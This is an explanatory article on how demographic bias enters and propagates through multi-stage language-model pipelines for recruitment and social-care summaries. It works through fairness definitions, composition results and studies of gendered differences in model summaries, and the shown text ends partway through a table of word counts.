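# Cascading bias in multi-stage language-model pipelines: what happens when summaries feed rankings and scores

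## What is a multi-stage language-model pipeline, and what does it mean for bias to cascade?

A language model is a program that takes in text and returns text, or a number computed from text. Organisations now often run several in a *pipeline*, where each model's output is the next model's input and each step is called a *stage*. Recruiters use pipelines to search, summarise and grade job applications, and some social-care services use language models to summarise case records for the people who decide on care. Bias cascades when a difference between demographic groups, or between two people who differ only in a demographic detail, enters at one stage and affects what later stages produce. The difference may grow, fade or turn into something else, and the evidence on which happens is mixed.

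### One résumé, four stages

Keisha Barnes, a fictional applicant, is one of 400 people who have applied to manage a warehouse. Her two-page résumé says that she has worked in logistics for eleven years, supervised a night shift of 24 people, helped to replace a stock-control system and earned a safety certificate. It also shows a two-year gap.

The first stage is retrieval. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software measures how close each résumé's list is to the job advertisement's, ranks all 400 résumés and keeps the top 50. The other 350 applications go no further. The model processes the whole résumé, including the name unless someone has removed it, but the stage outputs only each résumé's rank. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment software, states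 that "errors at an early stage bound what later stages can recover."

Keisha's résumé comes 31st, so a second model summarises it. The summary follows a format used in *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026): three sentences of fact from the résumé, then a fourth on how the experience suits the job, with "they" in place of "he" or "she". The summary drops the certificate, the gap and the name. It also adds *evaluative framing*, wording that judges the person. For example, the same line could become "led a night shift" or "supported night-shift operations". The name can influence which phrase the second model chooses, and so affect a later model that never receives the name.

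A third model reads the summary beside the job requirements and returns a score from 1 to 10. Keisha gets 6. Only the score is passed on, unless the system also stores the wording that led to it. A score is one way to ask for a judgment. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compares six, including a yes or no, a checklist that covers each qualification separately, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of a list. These differ in how much the model has to combine into a single answer and how much a person can check afterwards.

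The shortlist needs no model, only a cut-off, which here is 7. Keisha's 6 excludes her, just as a 2 would. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that an employer's system may reject an application below a set threshold before any human recruiter can review it.

### Where such pipelines run, and how much outsiders can see

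Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers who took part voluntarily. Its report *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Employers use the tools before anyone meets the candidate. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, the tools score and rank CVs and written applications, grade interview transcripts and run assessment games; in one example, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Only a few of the employers regularly reviewed outcomes for bias. The ICO identified no specific tools and did not study what happened to applicants, so its findings don't show how many of these systems contain a language model, or how many contain several.

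Vendors supply some of the missing detail in descriptions of their own products. Roy and colleagues draw on statements by Workday, whose software collects applications and builds candidate profiles; by Greenhouse, which extracts skills and job histories for matching; and by LinkedIn, which checks candidates against qualifications that a recruiter has approved. ZenML's *Building an Enterprise-Grade AI Agent for Recruiting at Scale* (2025), a second-hand summary of LinkedIn's own account, lists separate sub-agents for intake, sourcing, evaluation, outreach and screening. It describes how LinkedIn divides the work but not what text passes from one part to the next, which is what matters for a cascade.

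Researchers have had to fill the gap with designs they consider realistic. After interviewing several companies that use language models in hiring, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues modelled retrieval followed by summarising in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), but non-disclosure agreements keep the details private. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a different order as representative of production, in which a language model first puts the résumé and the advertisement into a structured form and an embedding model then ranks the candidates. The link from summary to scoring model is the least documented. Nghiem and colleagues write that hiring systems increasingly pass summaries to scoring models, citing a 2024 research framework and a *Forbes* article. This is weak evidence, though the arrangement is an obvious one to build.

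Zhao and Wei doubt that any public survey could fully reconstruct a production system, because the training data and experiments are private. Industry papers describe the architecture and sometimes report the result of a live test, while product pages give the order of operations and the figures the company chooses to publish. Regulators see actual failures but may withhold the provider's name. Even a customer may know little about the system it pays for. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 candidate–vacancy records from Barcelona's public employment agency. The records cover 2017 to 2022, so they mostly predate the current wave of language models. The vendor did not disclose its matching logic to the agency or the auditor, and nobody had recorded which candidates the search left out. Keisha's four-stage pipeline is best read as a composite of these accounts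 rather than as any one company's product.

In social care the chain is usually shorter. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, reports that services in the UK and the US use language models to summarise transcripts of care visits and condense long case notes. This is useful because an electronic care record can span decades and no practitioner has time to read it all. The summary then typically goes to a human care manager, who decides how urgent the case is and how much help to give. Unlike in hiring, where a flattering summary can help the applicant, a summary that makes an elderly woman seem to be coping well may reduce the support she gets, because services go to those in need.

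### Measuring a difference

The simplest measure is the *group disparity*, the difference in average score or selection rate between demographic groups. If 12% of one group and 9% of another reach the shortlist, the disparity is three percentage points. The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. In the Barcelona records, 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men reached the shortlist for mid-salary jobs, so the impact ratio for women was 7.43 / 9.45 = 0.786. US federal guidelines of 1978 made a ratio below 0.8 the usual warning sign. Galdón-Clavell treats this threshold as a benchmark with no legal force of its own. EU and Spanish law have no equivalent number.

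Neither figure shows why the groups differ. A *name swap* tests the cause more directly by changing the name on Keisha's résumé to Claire Barnes, leaving every other word the same, and running the pipeline again. If Claire scores 7 where Keisha scored 6, the name swap has raised the score by one point and moved the application over the cut-off.

Behind the test stands a definition, *counterfactual fairness*, which Rickman takes from Kusner and colleagues. A model is counterfactually fair to a person if its output would stay the same when only the demographic attribute changed. Formally, for a person with attribute *A* = *a* and other characteristics *X* = *x*, and for any other value *a′* of the attribute,

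$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} = y \mid A = a, X = x) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'} = y \mid A = a, X = x) \quad \text{for all } y.$$

Here Ŷ is the model's output, and the arrow in the subscript means "with the attribute set to this value". The definition compares probabilities because a model may give different answers on different runs. If Claire's file scores 7 in 80 runs out of 100, Keisha's must score 7 at the same rate, and the rates for every other score must match too. A name swap checks only part of this, because it leaves schools, addresses and career gaps in place, and Zhao and Wei point out that these can also hint at a person's group.

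Random variation is also why one name swap proves very little. The *noise floor* is how much the output varies when the same input is run again. If reruns change 4 scores in 100 and name swaps change 9 in 100, only the excess of 5 is evidence that the name has an effect. Nghiem and colleagues estimate the floor by running every version of a résumé twice. For retrieval, Seshadri and colleagues use a different baseline, replacing one White woman's name with another White woman's. Reruns measure random variation, while a swap within one group shows whether any change of name affects the output. If scores change more under name swaps than under reruns, the name matters, but the effect may come only from its spelling or rarity rather than from race or gender.

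A name can also change individual scores without creating an average gap between groups. Suppose ten applicants each go through the pipeline twice, once with each type of name. Five score a point higher with the Keisha-type name, and five score a point higher with the Claire-type name. The average gap is zero, yet the name has changed all ten scores. Nghiem and colleagues call this *symmetric instability* and distinguish it from directional bias, in which one group consistently gains. If the changes exceed the noise floor, they violate counterfactual fairness, even though the impact ratio may be exactly 1.

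### What a later stage can do with an earlier difference

Suppose a fixed judge grades the summaries of many résumés in both versions, and the Keisha summaries average 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. The scoring stage then uses those summaries, and the final scores may also differ by 0.4. The gap may instead grow to 0.6, which is *amplification*, meaning that a disparity is larger after a stage than before it, measured on the same scale. It may also shrink to 0.1, which is *attenuation*. *Transmission* is the share of the earlier difference that reappears in the next stage's output, so when the gap shrinks to 0.1, transmission is 0.1 / 0.4, or a quarter.

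The remaining possibility is that the bias changes in kind. The final scores might show no average gap between groups, while individual scores jump a point up or down when the name changes. The group bias has then become symmetric instability, and an audit that looks only at group averages would show an improvement. Nghiem and colleagues report a case much like this.

Amplification describes a change in the size of a gap without identifying its cause. If a gap grows from 0.4 to 0.6, the scoring model may be exaggerating what the summaries imply. It may also be carrying over the 0.4 and adding 0.2 of its own because the system showed it the name as well as the summary. Hiding the name from the scoring model would help only in the second case. Telling the two cases apart requires an experiment that varies the summary and the name separately.

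### When "compounding" has to be shown

Bias can grow or shrink as it moves down a pipeline. Galdón-Clavell calls cumulative disadvantage a characteristic feature of such systems, but the Barcelona figures show both patterns. Candidates from other EU countries had an impact ratio of 0.565 relative to Spanish candidates at the shortlist and 0.386 when the agency forwarded names to employers, so that gap widened, though missing data on origin makes the figure only indicative. Differences between age groups were smaller at hiring than at the shortlist.

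To show that bias compounds, a study has to measure the same disparity before and after a stage, not just find bias at two stages. Seshadri and colleagues tested retrieval and summarising separately. For summaries, they counted how often statistical tests found a difference in features such as tone and reading ease. For retrieval, they counted how many top-ranked résumés dropped out after a swap. Both measures are sensible, but a percentage on one can't be converted into a percentage on the other. Summaries don't come with scores, so a cleaner design has the same judge score the original résumé and then its summary.

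Anyone who claims that bias grew between stages has to specify the scale, because a ratio and a difference can point to opposite conclusions even when both are calculated from the same survival rates. For example, 10% of one group and 8% of another might survive an early stage, while 2% and 1.5% of each group's original applicants survive a later one. The impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.75, which looks like amplification, but the gap would shrink from 2 percentage points to 0.5, which looks like attenuation.

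The pool of people also changes between stages. If retrieval was biased against one group, the members who got through may be stronger than average, and a raw comparison of scores could hide the earlier harm or even appear to reverse it. Name swaps avoid this problem as long as both versions of each résumé go on to the next stage, including any version that retrieval would have dropped.

### Differences that were already in the record

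Some differences are already in the documents a pipeline receives. For example, a social worker may have described an old man's falls in clinical detail and an old woman's as "some trouble on the stairs". A model that summarises both notes faithfully will pass on this difference without having caused it. Rickman ruled this out by making male and female versions of the same care records and checking that the two matched apart from the gendered words, so any systematic difference between the summaries had to come from the summarising model.

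That control also prevents the test from detecting unfairness in the notes themselves. If the social worker understated the woman's falls, changing "Mrs" to "Mr" produces a version that understates a man's falls in the same words. The model treats the two versions alike and passes the test, but the woman still gets too little help.

Audits of real outcomes capture everything that happened to people, whatever its source, but they make it hard to tell where it came from. Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform's filtering and the agency analysts' choices, and had no data on qualifications. A low impact ratio in such an audit is a reason to run name swaps on each stage, but the audit is still worth doing even if name swaps show no differences.

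## How can stages that each look fair add up to an unfair result?

An employer's pipeline can meet the 0.8 benchmark at every stage and still fall below it overall. The simplest reason is that the stages' impact ratios multiply. Suppose 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B enter a three-stage pipeline, and each stage passes 50% of the remaining A candidates and 45% of the remaining B candidates. Every stage has an impact ratio of 0.9, but about 125 A candidates and 91 B candidates pass all three, for an overall ratio of about 0.73.

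| | Group A left | Group B left | Impact ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| After stage 1 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 |
| After stage 2 | 250 | 203 | 0.81 |
| After stage 3 | 125 | 91 | 0.73 |

The overall ratio is the product of the stage ratios, provided each one counts only the people who reached that stage. Three stages with a ratio of about 0.93 each give an overall ratio of about 0.8, as do four stages at about 0.95. The overall ratio keeps falling if later stages also favour group A, but this calculation can't predict whether they will.

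### A small shift and a strict cut-off

The impact ratio can also fall when the later stages add no bias. Suppose scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and group B's average is 0.1 standard deviations lower. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, is 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, the difference is 0.15 points, which few people would notice in a table of averages.

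A cut-off that admits the top half of group A admits 46% of group B, a ratio of 0.92. The ratio falls to about 0.84 if the cut-off admits only the top 10% of A, and to about 0.76 at the top 1%. This happens because B's bell curve of scores sits slightly to the left of A's, and a bell curve thins out proportionally faster further from the middle, so the same small shift removes a larger share of B candidates at higher cut-offs.

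If a pipeline ranks people once and then tightens the cut-off from 10% to 1%, the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's falls, even though the gap in scores stays at 0.1 standard deviations. Comparing the score gap before and after a stage, or the ratios at the same selection rate, shows whether that stage made the scores more biased. Whether or not it did, fewer people from group B get the job.

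Real scores are less evenly spread than this. A model that returns whole numbers from 1 to 10 gives many applicants the same score, so the effect of a small shift depends on how many applicants score close to the cut-off. If a third of applicants score 6 or 7 and the cut-off is 7, a slight shift in one direction can change the result for many of them.

### When summaries reveal less about one group

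Two equally good groups can fare differently if the summaries give the scoring model more information about one of them. Suppose true quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and each summary gives a noisy reading of it that is right on average. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in those readings that comes from true quality. Suppose it is 0.8 for group A and 0.6 for group B, perhaps because the summariser leaves out more relevant information from B's résumés.

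A scorer that knows this should trust B's summaries less, which means pulling its estimates for B further towards the average. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, give the formula for the best estimate:

$$\text{estimate} = m + r_G\,(s - m), \qquad r_G = \frac{V}{V + N_G}$$

Here s is the summary's reading, m and V are the average and variance of true quality, N_G is the variance of the noise in group G, and the fraction r_G is the reliability. Two candidates who both have a reading of 1.5 get estimates of 1.2 in group A and 0.9 in group B, so with a cut-off at 1 only the candidate from A passes. Across the whole pool, 13.2% of A and 9.8% of B pass, an impact ratio of about 0.75. The scorer's estimates were the best possible from the summaries, which had already lost information about the candidates.

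If the scorer instead takes every reading at face value, group B has the advantage. Noise produces more very high readings in group B, as well as more very low ones, so 21.9% of B pass, compared with 18.6% of A. Emelianov and colleagues prove that, for normal distributions in general, face-value scoring favours the group with noisier readings and optimal discounting favours the other group when fewer than half the candidates pass. Both effects reverse when more than half pass.

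They also prove that, in a single selection, requiring equal selection rates always selects people of higher average quality than face-value scoring does. Equal rates replace some people from the noisier group who got lucky readings with people who have better evidence behind them. A language model has no reliability figure to apply, so it might mark down a thin summary or overlook what is missing, and only a test would show which it does.

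Gathering more evidence helps make screening fair, but not if every candidate gets the same amount. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019) models an employer who gives each candidate several pass-or-fail tests that are sometimes wrong. Suppose each test errs 10% of the time for group A and 30% for group B, and candidates must pass two out of three. By the paper's formula, the employer rejects 2.8% of skilled A candidates and 21.6% of skilled B candidates.

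They find that, in general, when error rates differ between groups, giving everyone the same number of tests and applying the same rule produces different outcomes for the groups. To equalize outcomes, an employer has to test the group with the higher error rate more or be slower to reject its members. The number of tests that guarantees a given accuracy grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the error rate, so group B in this example would need about four times as many. The proof also assumes that errors are independent across tests. Three summaries of one résumé by the same model would probably leave out many of the same things, so the original résumé is a better second source than another summary.

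### A later stage can undo an earlier gap

Disparities can also disappear at a later stage. Suppose again that quality follows the same bell curve in both groups, and that the first stage measures it perfectly but sets the bar at 0 for group A and 0.2 for group B. It passes 50% of A and 42.1% of B, a ratio of 0.84. The second stage also measures quality perfectly, but sets the bar at 1 for everyone. The B candidates whom the first stage unfairly excluded all had a quality between 0 and 0.2, so none would have reached 1. The two stages together therefore pass 15.9% of each group.

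An audit of the second stage alone would be misleading. The B candidates who reach it have survived a stricter cut, so they average 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the A candidates. The second stage passes 37.7% of the B candidates it receives and 31.7% of the A candidates. It therefore appears biased against A, with a pass-rate ratio of 0.84, although it applies the same accurate rule to everyone.

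The effect of the stricter bar cancels out fully only if both stages measure the same thing. If the first stage's score has a correlation of only 0.7 with quality, some excellent B candidates fall below the bar, the second stage can't recover them, and the final ratio is about 0.95. If the score is unrelated to quality, the final ratio stays at 0.84.

In *From Models to Systems*, Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024) prove a related limit for systems that recommend jobs to users. They compare one group of users with a reference population made up of the kinds of user found in both groups. If the best job retrieved is, on average, better for the group than for the reference population by more than ε, a gap in benefit remains even when every later stage is ideal. That gap is at least ε times the smallest weight the group places on any outcome the system predicts. The theorem concerns the people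 who see the list rather than people ranked on it, but later stages in hiring face the same obstacle.

### What counts as qualified at each stage

Selection rates ignore whether candidates can do the job. *Equal opportunity* looks only at those who can. With Y = 1 for a qualified person, Ŷ = 1 for a positive decision and A for group membership, it requires

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1).$$

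Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, asked when this kind of fairness carries over from two stages to the final decision. They use a version with a margin, so that an employer can compensate for known bias against a minority. With A = 0 for the majority, a decision satisfies (1+ε)-equal opportunity if

$$(1+\varepsilon)\,P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) \le P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1).$$

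When ε is 0, this asks only that qualified minority candidates do no worse than qualified majority candidates.

For an employer who interviews people and then hires some of them, the two margins multiply to give (1+ε)(1+δ) under these conditions:

- The interview stage achieves the margin 1+ε among people qualified for the job.
- The hiring stage achieves the margin 1+δ among job-qualified people who had an interview.
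- Nobody gets hired without an interview.

The condition on interviews is the hard one to meet. Employers would normally judge that stage by whether it picks the people whose applications deserve an interview. But Bower and colleagues point out that someone well suited to a job can have a poor résumé because they never had guidance on writing one.

In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 people who could do the job, but 90 in A have résumés that show it, compared with 60 in B. The first stage interviews 80% of the people with good résumés in each group and nobody else, so it offers equal opportunity as measured by résumés. The employer then hires half of the qualified people it interviews from each group. It hires 36 qualified people from A and 24 from B, a B-to-A ratio of 0.67. Leaving the safety certificate out of Keisha's summary creates the same problem one step later, because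 a scorer can be fair to everyone whose summary looks qualified and still be unfair to qualified people.

Bower and colleagues also work through an example of correcting a bias at different stages. A company has 100 applicants, ten of them from a minority, and will interview 20 and hire two. If it makes minority applicants three times as likely to get an interview, it interviews five of them and hires 0.5 on average. If it leaves the interviews alone and triples their chances at the hiring stage, it again hires 0.5 on average.

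A later stage can correct an earlier bias on average but still fail to correct it in many individual rounds. In another version of the example, the interview stage makes minority applicants a third as likely to get through, so the company interviews 0.71 of them on average. A threefold boost at the hiring stage brings expected minority hires back to 0.2, the figure without bias at any stage. But if the company picks each of the ten interviewees independently, it will interview no minority applicants in almost half of such rounds, and a boost at hiring can't help then. This is why Bower and colleagues stress getting the first stage right.

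### Whom the stage was tested on

A 2019 paper appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that fair stages always produce a fair result. Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, call a pipeline *locally fair* if both groups pass at the same rate at every stage, counting only the people who reached it:

$$P(\hat{y}_i = 1 \mid \hat{y}_{i-1}=1, x_s=0) = P(\hat{y}_i = 1 \mid \hat{y}_{i-1}=1, x_s=1) \quad \text{for every stage } i.$$

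Here x_s marks the group and ŷ_i = 1 means the person passed stage i. *Global fairness* requires only that the groups' pass rates match at the last stage, k, so that P(ŷ_k = 1 | x_s = 0) = P(ŷ_k = 1 | x_s = 1). Local fairness implies global fairness. The same holds for equal opportunity if both definitions count only good candidates.

The two papers don't conflict, because the 2019 model uses a single definition of a good candidate for the whole pipeline, while the problem in *Fair Pipelines* arises when stages use different ones. Local fairness also requires exact equality, so the stages with ratios of 0.9 in the multiplication example would fail it.

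Local fairness compares the people who reached a stage, but a vendor might well test a scoring model on a general sample of applicants. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) contains an example of why the difference matters. Half of group A has a 100% chance of a positive decision and the other half has a 50% chance, while everyone in group B has a 75% chance, so both groups average 75%.

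Dwork and Ilvento consider people who get two independent tries and need only one success, such as students who apply to two colleges. At least one try succeeds for 87.5% of group A and 93.75% of group B. In a pipeline, a candidate has to succeed both times. With the same chances, 62.5% of A and 56.25% of B get through, so the advantage moves to A. Each stage passes a test of equal rates on the full pool, but among the people who survive the first stage, the second accepts 83% of A and 75% of B. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system is "insufficient to safely draw either positive or negative conclusions" about its fairness. In the cancellation example, a negative conclusion would be wrong, because the final result is even although both stages fail a test of equal rates.

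### The price of fairness at every stage

If local fairness guarantees a fair result, an employer could require it at every stage, but early stages would then have to satisfy the rule before seeing much evidence about anyone. Emelianov and colleagues measure the resulting loss in *precision*, the share of selected people who turn out to be good. Their *price of local fairness* is the best precision possible under global fairness divided by the best possible under local fairness. It is at least 1 and at most the smaller of 1/α_k and 1/P(y = 1), where α_k is the share of candidates selected at the end and P(y = 1) is the share who are good. If 30% of candidates are selected at the end, the price is at most 3.33.

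To measure how much precision is lost by requiring fairness at every stage, they split the features in three public datasets, on income, criminal risk and credit, between two artificial selection stages. In some cases the globally fair rule, which had to be fair only at the end, was 1.6 times as precise as the locally fair rule, making the locally fair rule 37.5% less precise. (The paper's introduction puts the reduction at 60%, but 60% is how much more precise the globally fair rule was.) However, when only the final result had to be fair, first-stage selection rates could differ between groups by as much as 60 percentage points.

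The loss depended heavily on when the system learned group membership. It was generally small when the system could use this information from the first stage and larger when it could use it only at the second. However, when group membership was hidden at the first stage, rules that had to be fair only at the end stayed closer to fair along the way. All these figures come from a system that knows every relevant probability exactly and uses only a handful of features. They show that the loss can be substantial, but a recruiter couldn't use them to estimate its own.

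### Similar people, different competition

Group rates can match while two equally good people get very different treatment. *Individual fairness* addresses this by requiring similar outcomes for similar people. In the version that Dwork and Ilvento use, a classifier C is individually fair if, for every pair of people u and v,

$$\mathcal{D}(u,v) \ge d(\tilde{C}(u), \tilde{C}(v)).$$

𝒟 measures how different the two people are for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the total variation distance between the probabilities of their outcomes. For a yes-or-no decision, d is the difference between their chances of a yes. Someone has to supply 𝒟, which in hiring means agreeing on which candidates are equally good.

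If two candidates with 𝒟 = 0.1 have a 90% and an 80% chance of passing each stage, then each stage alone is fair. But their chances of passing two independent stages are 81% and 64%, a gap of 17 points where the definition allows 10. Over *k* such stages, the gap can't exceed *k* times 𝒟.

Dwork and Ilvento consider cases where people need only one success out of several decisions. They prove that for any task on which people differ, some set of individually fair classifiers gives an unfair combined result, even if every classifier assesses everyone. They prove the same for tasks that compete for one person, such as when two advertisers bid for the same slot on a screen. However, if a set of decisions is fair in combination and gives everyone at least a 50% chance of one success, adding another fair decision with at least a 50% chance for everyone keeps the combination fair.

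A symmetric result holds for pipelines. If every stage is fair and gives each person at most a 50% chance, the gap between two people's overall chances stays within 𝒟. This offers little reassurance for a selective employer, because the weaker candidate's relative chance can still fall. If two candidates have 50% and 40% chances at each stage, their chances of passing two stages are 25% and 16%. The gap narrows from 10 points to 9, but the weaker candidate's chance relative to the stronger one's falls from 0.8 to 0.64.

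This pattern breaks down when a stage compares candidates with one another. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies *cohort pipelines*, in which a first stage picks a group and a second scores its members, whose scores may depend on who else is in the group. The second stage satisfies *intra-cohort individual fairness* if 𝒟(u,v) ≥ |f(C,u) − f(C,v)| for any u and v in the same cohort C, where f is the score. This definition does not restrict differences between cohorts. A company could divide all candidates into fixed teams, choose one team at random, and give every member the top score if it is one particular team and zero otherwise. Everyone would have an equal chance of selection and teammates would get the same score, but two identical people on different teams can differ in whether they have any chance of scoring above zero.

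Their more realistic example involves promotion. Alice and Frank both have a qualification of 0.8. Alice works with Eve, who also has 0.8, and Bob, who has 0.7. Frank's closest rival is George, at 0.6. The company promotes one person per team on average, and favours the most qualified as far as fairness within each team permits. Alice's chance of promotion is 35% and Frank's is 57%. Even George has a 36% chance, slightly better than Alice's. A company could create teams like Alice's with good intentions, by placing talented members of a minority together so they can support each other.

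The hiring equivalent is a model that receives summaries in batches and ranks each batch. Dwork and colleagues give conditions that make the first stage safe for any scoring rule from a known family. For each pair u and v, they cluster the cohorts that the two could join so that, within a cluster, no permitted rule can give them scores more than 2α𝒟(u,v) apart, with α at least 0.5. The first stage must be individually fair, and once u and v have been selected, their probability distributions over the clusters must differ by at most α𝒟(u,v) in total variation. If both conditions hold, their final score distributions differ by at most 2α𝒟(u,v), using a distance that counts small differences in score as small.

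Similar people have to face similar competition. This condition holds automatically if the scorer ignores the rest of the cohort, which is a good reason to have a model score each summary separately. A fixed number of places makes candidates compete again, and a hard cut-off separates near-equals even without one. *Fair and Optimal Cohort Selection for Linear Utilities* (Bairaktari, Nguyen and Ullman, 2021) gives a way to fill exactly *k* places fairly. The method treats fair scores as probabilities, raises or lowers them all by the same amount, stopping at 0 and 1, until they add up to *k*, and then draws lots with those chances. The adjustment never increases the differences between candidates. Employers may find it hard to defend a lottery to the people who lose it, though a cut-off at 7 is also fairly arbitrary for someone who scored 6.

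### When a stage passes on text

All of these models pass on a yes, a no or a number, whereas a summariser passes on text and rejects nobody. Its pass rate is 100% for both groups and its impact ratio is 1, so the multiplication rule cannot detect bias in the summaries. Any harm appears in the scores one stage later, where it is easy to blame on the scorer.

The noise model comes closer, because a summary is an imperfect reading of a résumé. But in that model errors raise readings as often as they lower them, which needn't be true of omissions. A candidate looks weaker if the summary omits a certificate and stronger if it omits a two-year gap. If a summariser omits certificates more often for one group, that group's readings become lower on average as well as less reliable, and the ratio of 0.75 in the earlier example could become much worse.

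A summary can also reveal a person's group to the next stage. Even without a name, it may hint at the group through a college or a sports club, and these hints vary from one summary to the next. In the 2019 model by Emelianov and colleagues, by contrast, the system observes group membership at a definite stage or never.

Individual fairness has a more basic problem here, because it requires a distance between outputs. Total variation treats any two different texts as completely different, so "led a night shift" is as far from "ran a night shift" as it is from "supported night-shift operations". Dwork and colleagues faced a simpler version of this problem with numbers. If one candidate always scores 0.7 and another always scores slightly higher or lower, the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum. They solved this by using a distance that accounts for how close the scores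 are.

Summaries have no natural scale of this kind, so how much two of them differ depends on the model that scores them. Wording that makes no difference to one scorer may change another's score by a point. Anyone testing a summariser for fairness therefore has to specify the scorer, or a range of scorers, much as the cohort theorem fixes a family of scoring rules in advance. This step is necessary even in a simple model where each stage adds its own bias to the bias it inherits, because a difference in wording has to be converted into a difference in scores before the two can be added.

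## Do models summarise the same record differently for different people?

Some models summarise the same record differently depending on who it describes, while others show no measurable difference on the same records. The clearest evidence comes from social care, where one model's summaries made women's needs sound less serious than identical needs in men, while another's described them similarly on average.

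### Four ways for two summaries to differ

Suppose a care record says that a retired teacher has diabetes, has fallen twice and cannot climb the stairs. A model summarises a male version and a female version. The summaries could differ in any of these ways (the phrases are invented):

| What differs | Male version | Female version |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts stay in | "diabetes and two falls" | "diabetes" |
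| How the summary words them | "cannot climb stairs" | "finds the stairs difficult" |
| What the model makes up | "has diabetes" | "has diabetes and anxiety" |
| Whether it repeats the attribute | "a retired teacher" | "a retired woman teacher" |

Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, use *inclusion bias* for differences in what a summary keeps and *hallucination bias* for differences in what the model makes up. Rickman uses *linguistic bias* for differences in the wording of the same facts.

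If a summary omits the falls, no later stage can take them into account unless it goes back to the record. Softer wording keeps the fact but changes how serious it sounds. Repeating the attribute may do no harm to a human reader, but it reveals the person's group to the next model. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) masks demographic words before comparing summaries, so its tests pick up only differences in the choice of facts and wording.

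### Who gets into a news summary

A news article usually names several people, and a summariser has to leave some out. Steen and Markert took 683 articles and changed first names, pronouns and titles so that half the people in each were men and half were women. They made 20 versions of each article, with different people as the men and women. Their inclusion score compares the odds that a summary mentions a person of each gender:

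$$\text{inclusion score} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)} - 1$$

Here p₁ is the chance of being mentioned for the gender that summaries mention more often, and p₂ is the chance for the other gender. If summaries mention 50% of the men and 40% of the women, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the score is 0.5. Steen and Markert tested seven models, from Meta's BART to Llama 2, and all scored 0.04 or less. To check that the method could detect bias, they told one Llama 2 model to focus on the women in the text, and its score rose to 0.71.

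However, when the models added people who were not in the original articles, between 81% and 94% of those whose gender the researchers could identify were men, depending on the model. Many were public figures such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Richard Nixon, whose names the models seem to have learned in training and associated with the period of the articles. A model has less opportunity to make this kind of error when it summarises a private person's résumé or care record.

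One version of BART also tended to mark women as exceptions. Its summaries contained "first woman" or "first female" 23 times, typically for someone taking up a powerful position, but "first man" only once and "first male" never. Sometimes the description was also false, because it was not in the article.

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, ran the same test on eight later models, which were not consistently fairer than the older ones. Inclusion scores stayed low, between 0.007 and 0.088. Hallucination scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.5, and Claude 4 had the highest. The maximum score, 0.5, means that every person the model invented had the same gender, even if it invented only a handful. GPT-4.1 shifted the balance of gendered words between article and summary by 0.126, more than any of the seven older models had.

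### The London care records

A care record is about one person, so a summary of it selects among facts rather than among people. Rickman used real descriptions of older people's needs, written by social workers for a London local authority between 2010 and 2020. He kept texts of 200 to 500 words and removed those that would make no sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a history of mastectomy. This left 617 records, 361 originally about women and 256 about men, with an average age of 82.5.

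Four models summarised a male and a female version of each record. They were BART and Google's T5, both from 2019, and Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024. Each model summarised each version six times, five times with length limits from 50 to 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and once with no limit. That makes 29,616 summaries (617 records × 2 versions × 4 models × 6 length settings), or 14,808 pairs. The press release from the London School of Economics, where Rickman works, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), gives 29,616 pairs, double the actual number.

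Rickman first used two automatic classifiers to measure sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the text sounds. SiEBERT, which labels each sentence positive or negative, rated about four percentage points more of the text as positive in Gemma's summaries of women than of men. Regard found a gap of 0.007 in the same direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3 showed no significant gap on either classifier. T5's summaries were slightly more positive about men on both, and the two classifiers gave conflicting results for BART.

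Sentiment is a crude measure here. The two classifiers' scores correlated at only 0.09, and neither had been trained on care records. Rickman discarded a third classifier because it scored the male and female versions of the original records differently, and its own bias would have looked like bias in the summaries. Rickman (2025) describes this check in the working-paper version.

He then counted words from four lists, each covering a theme:

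| Terms about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective judgments, such as "rude" | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

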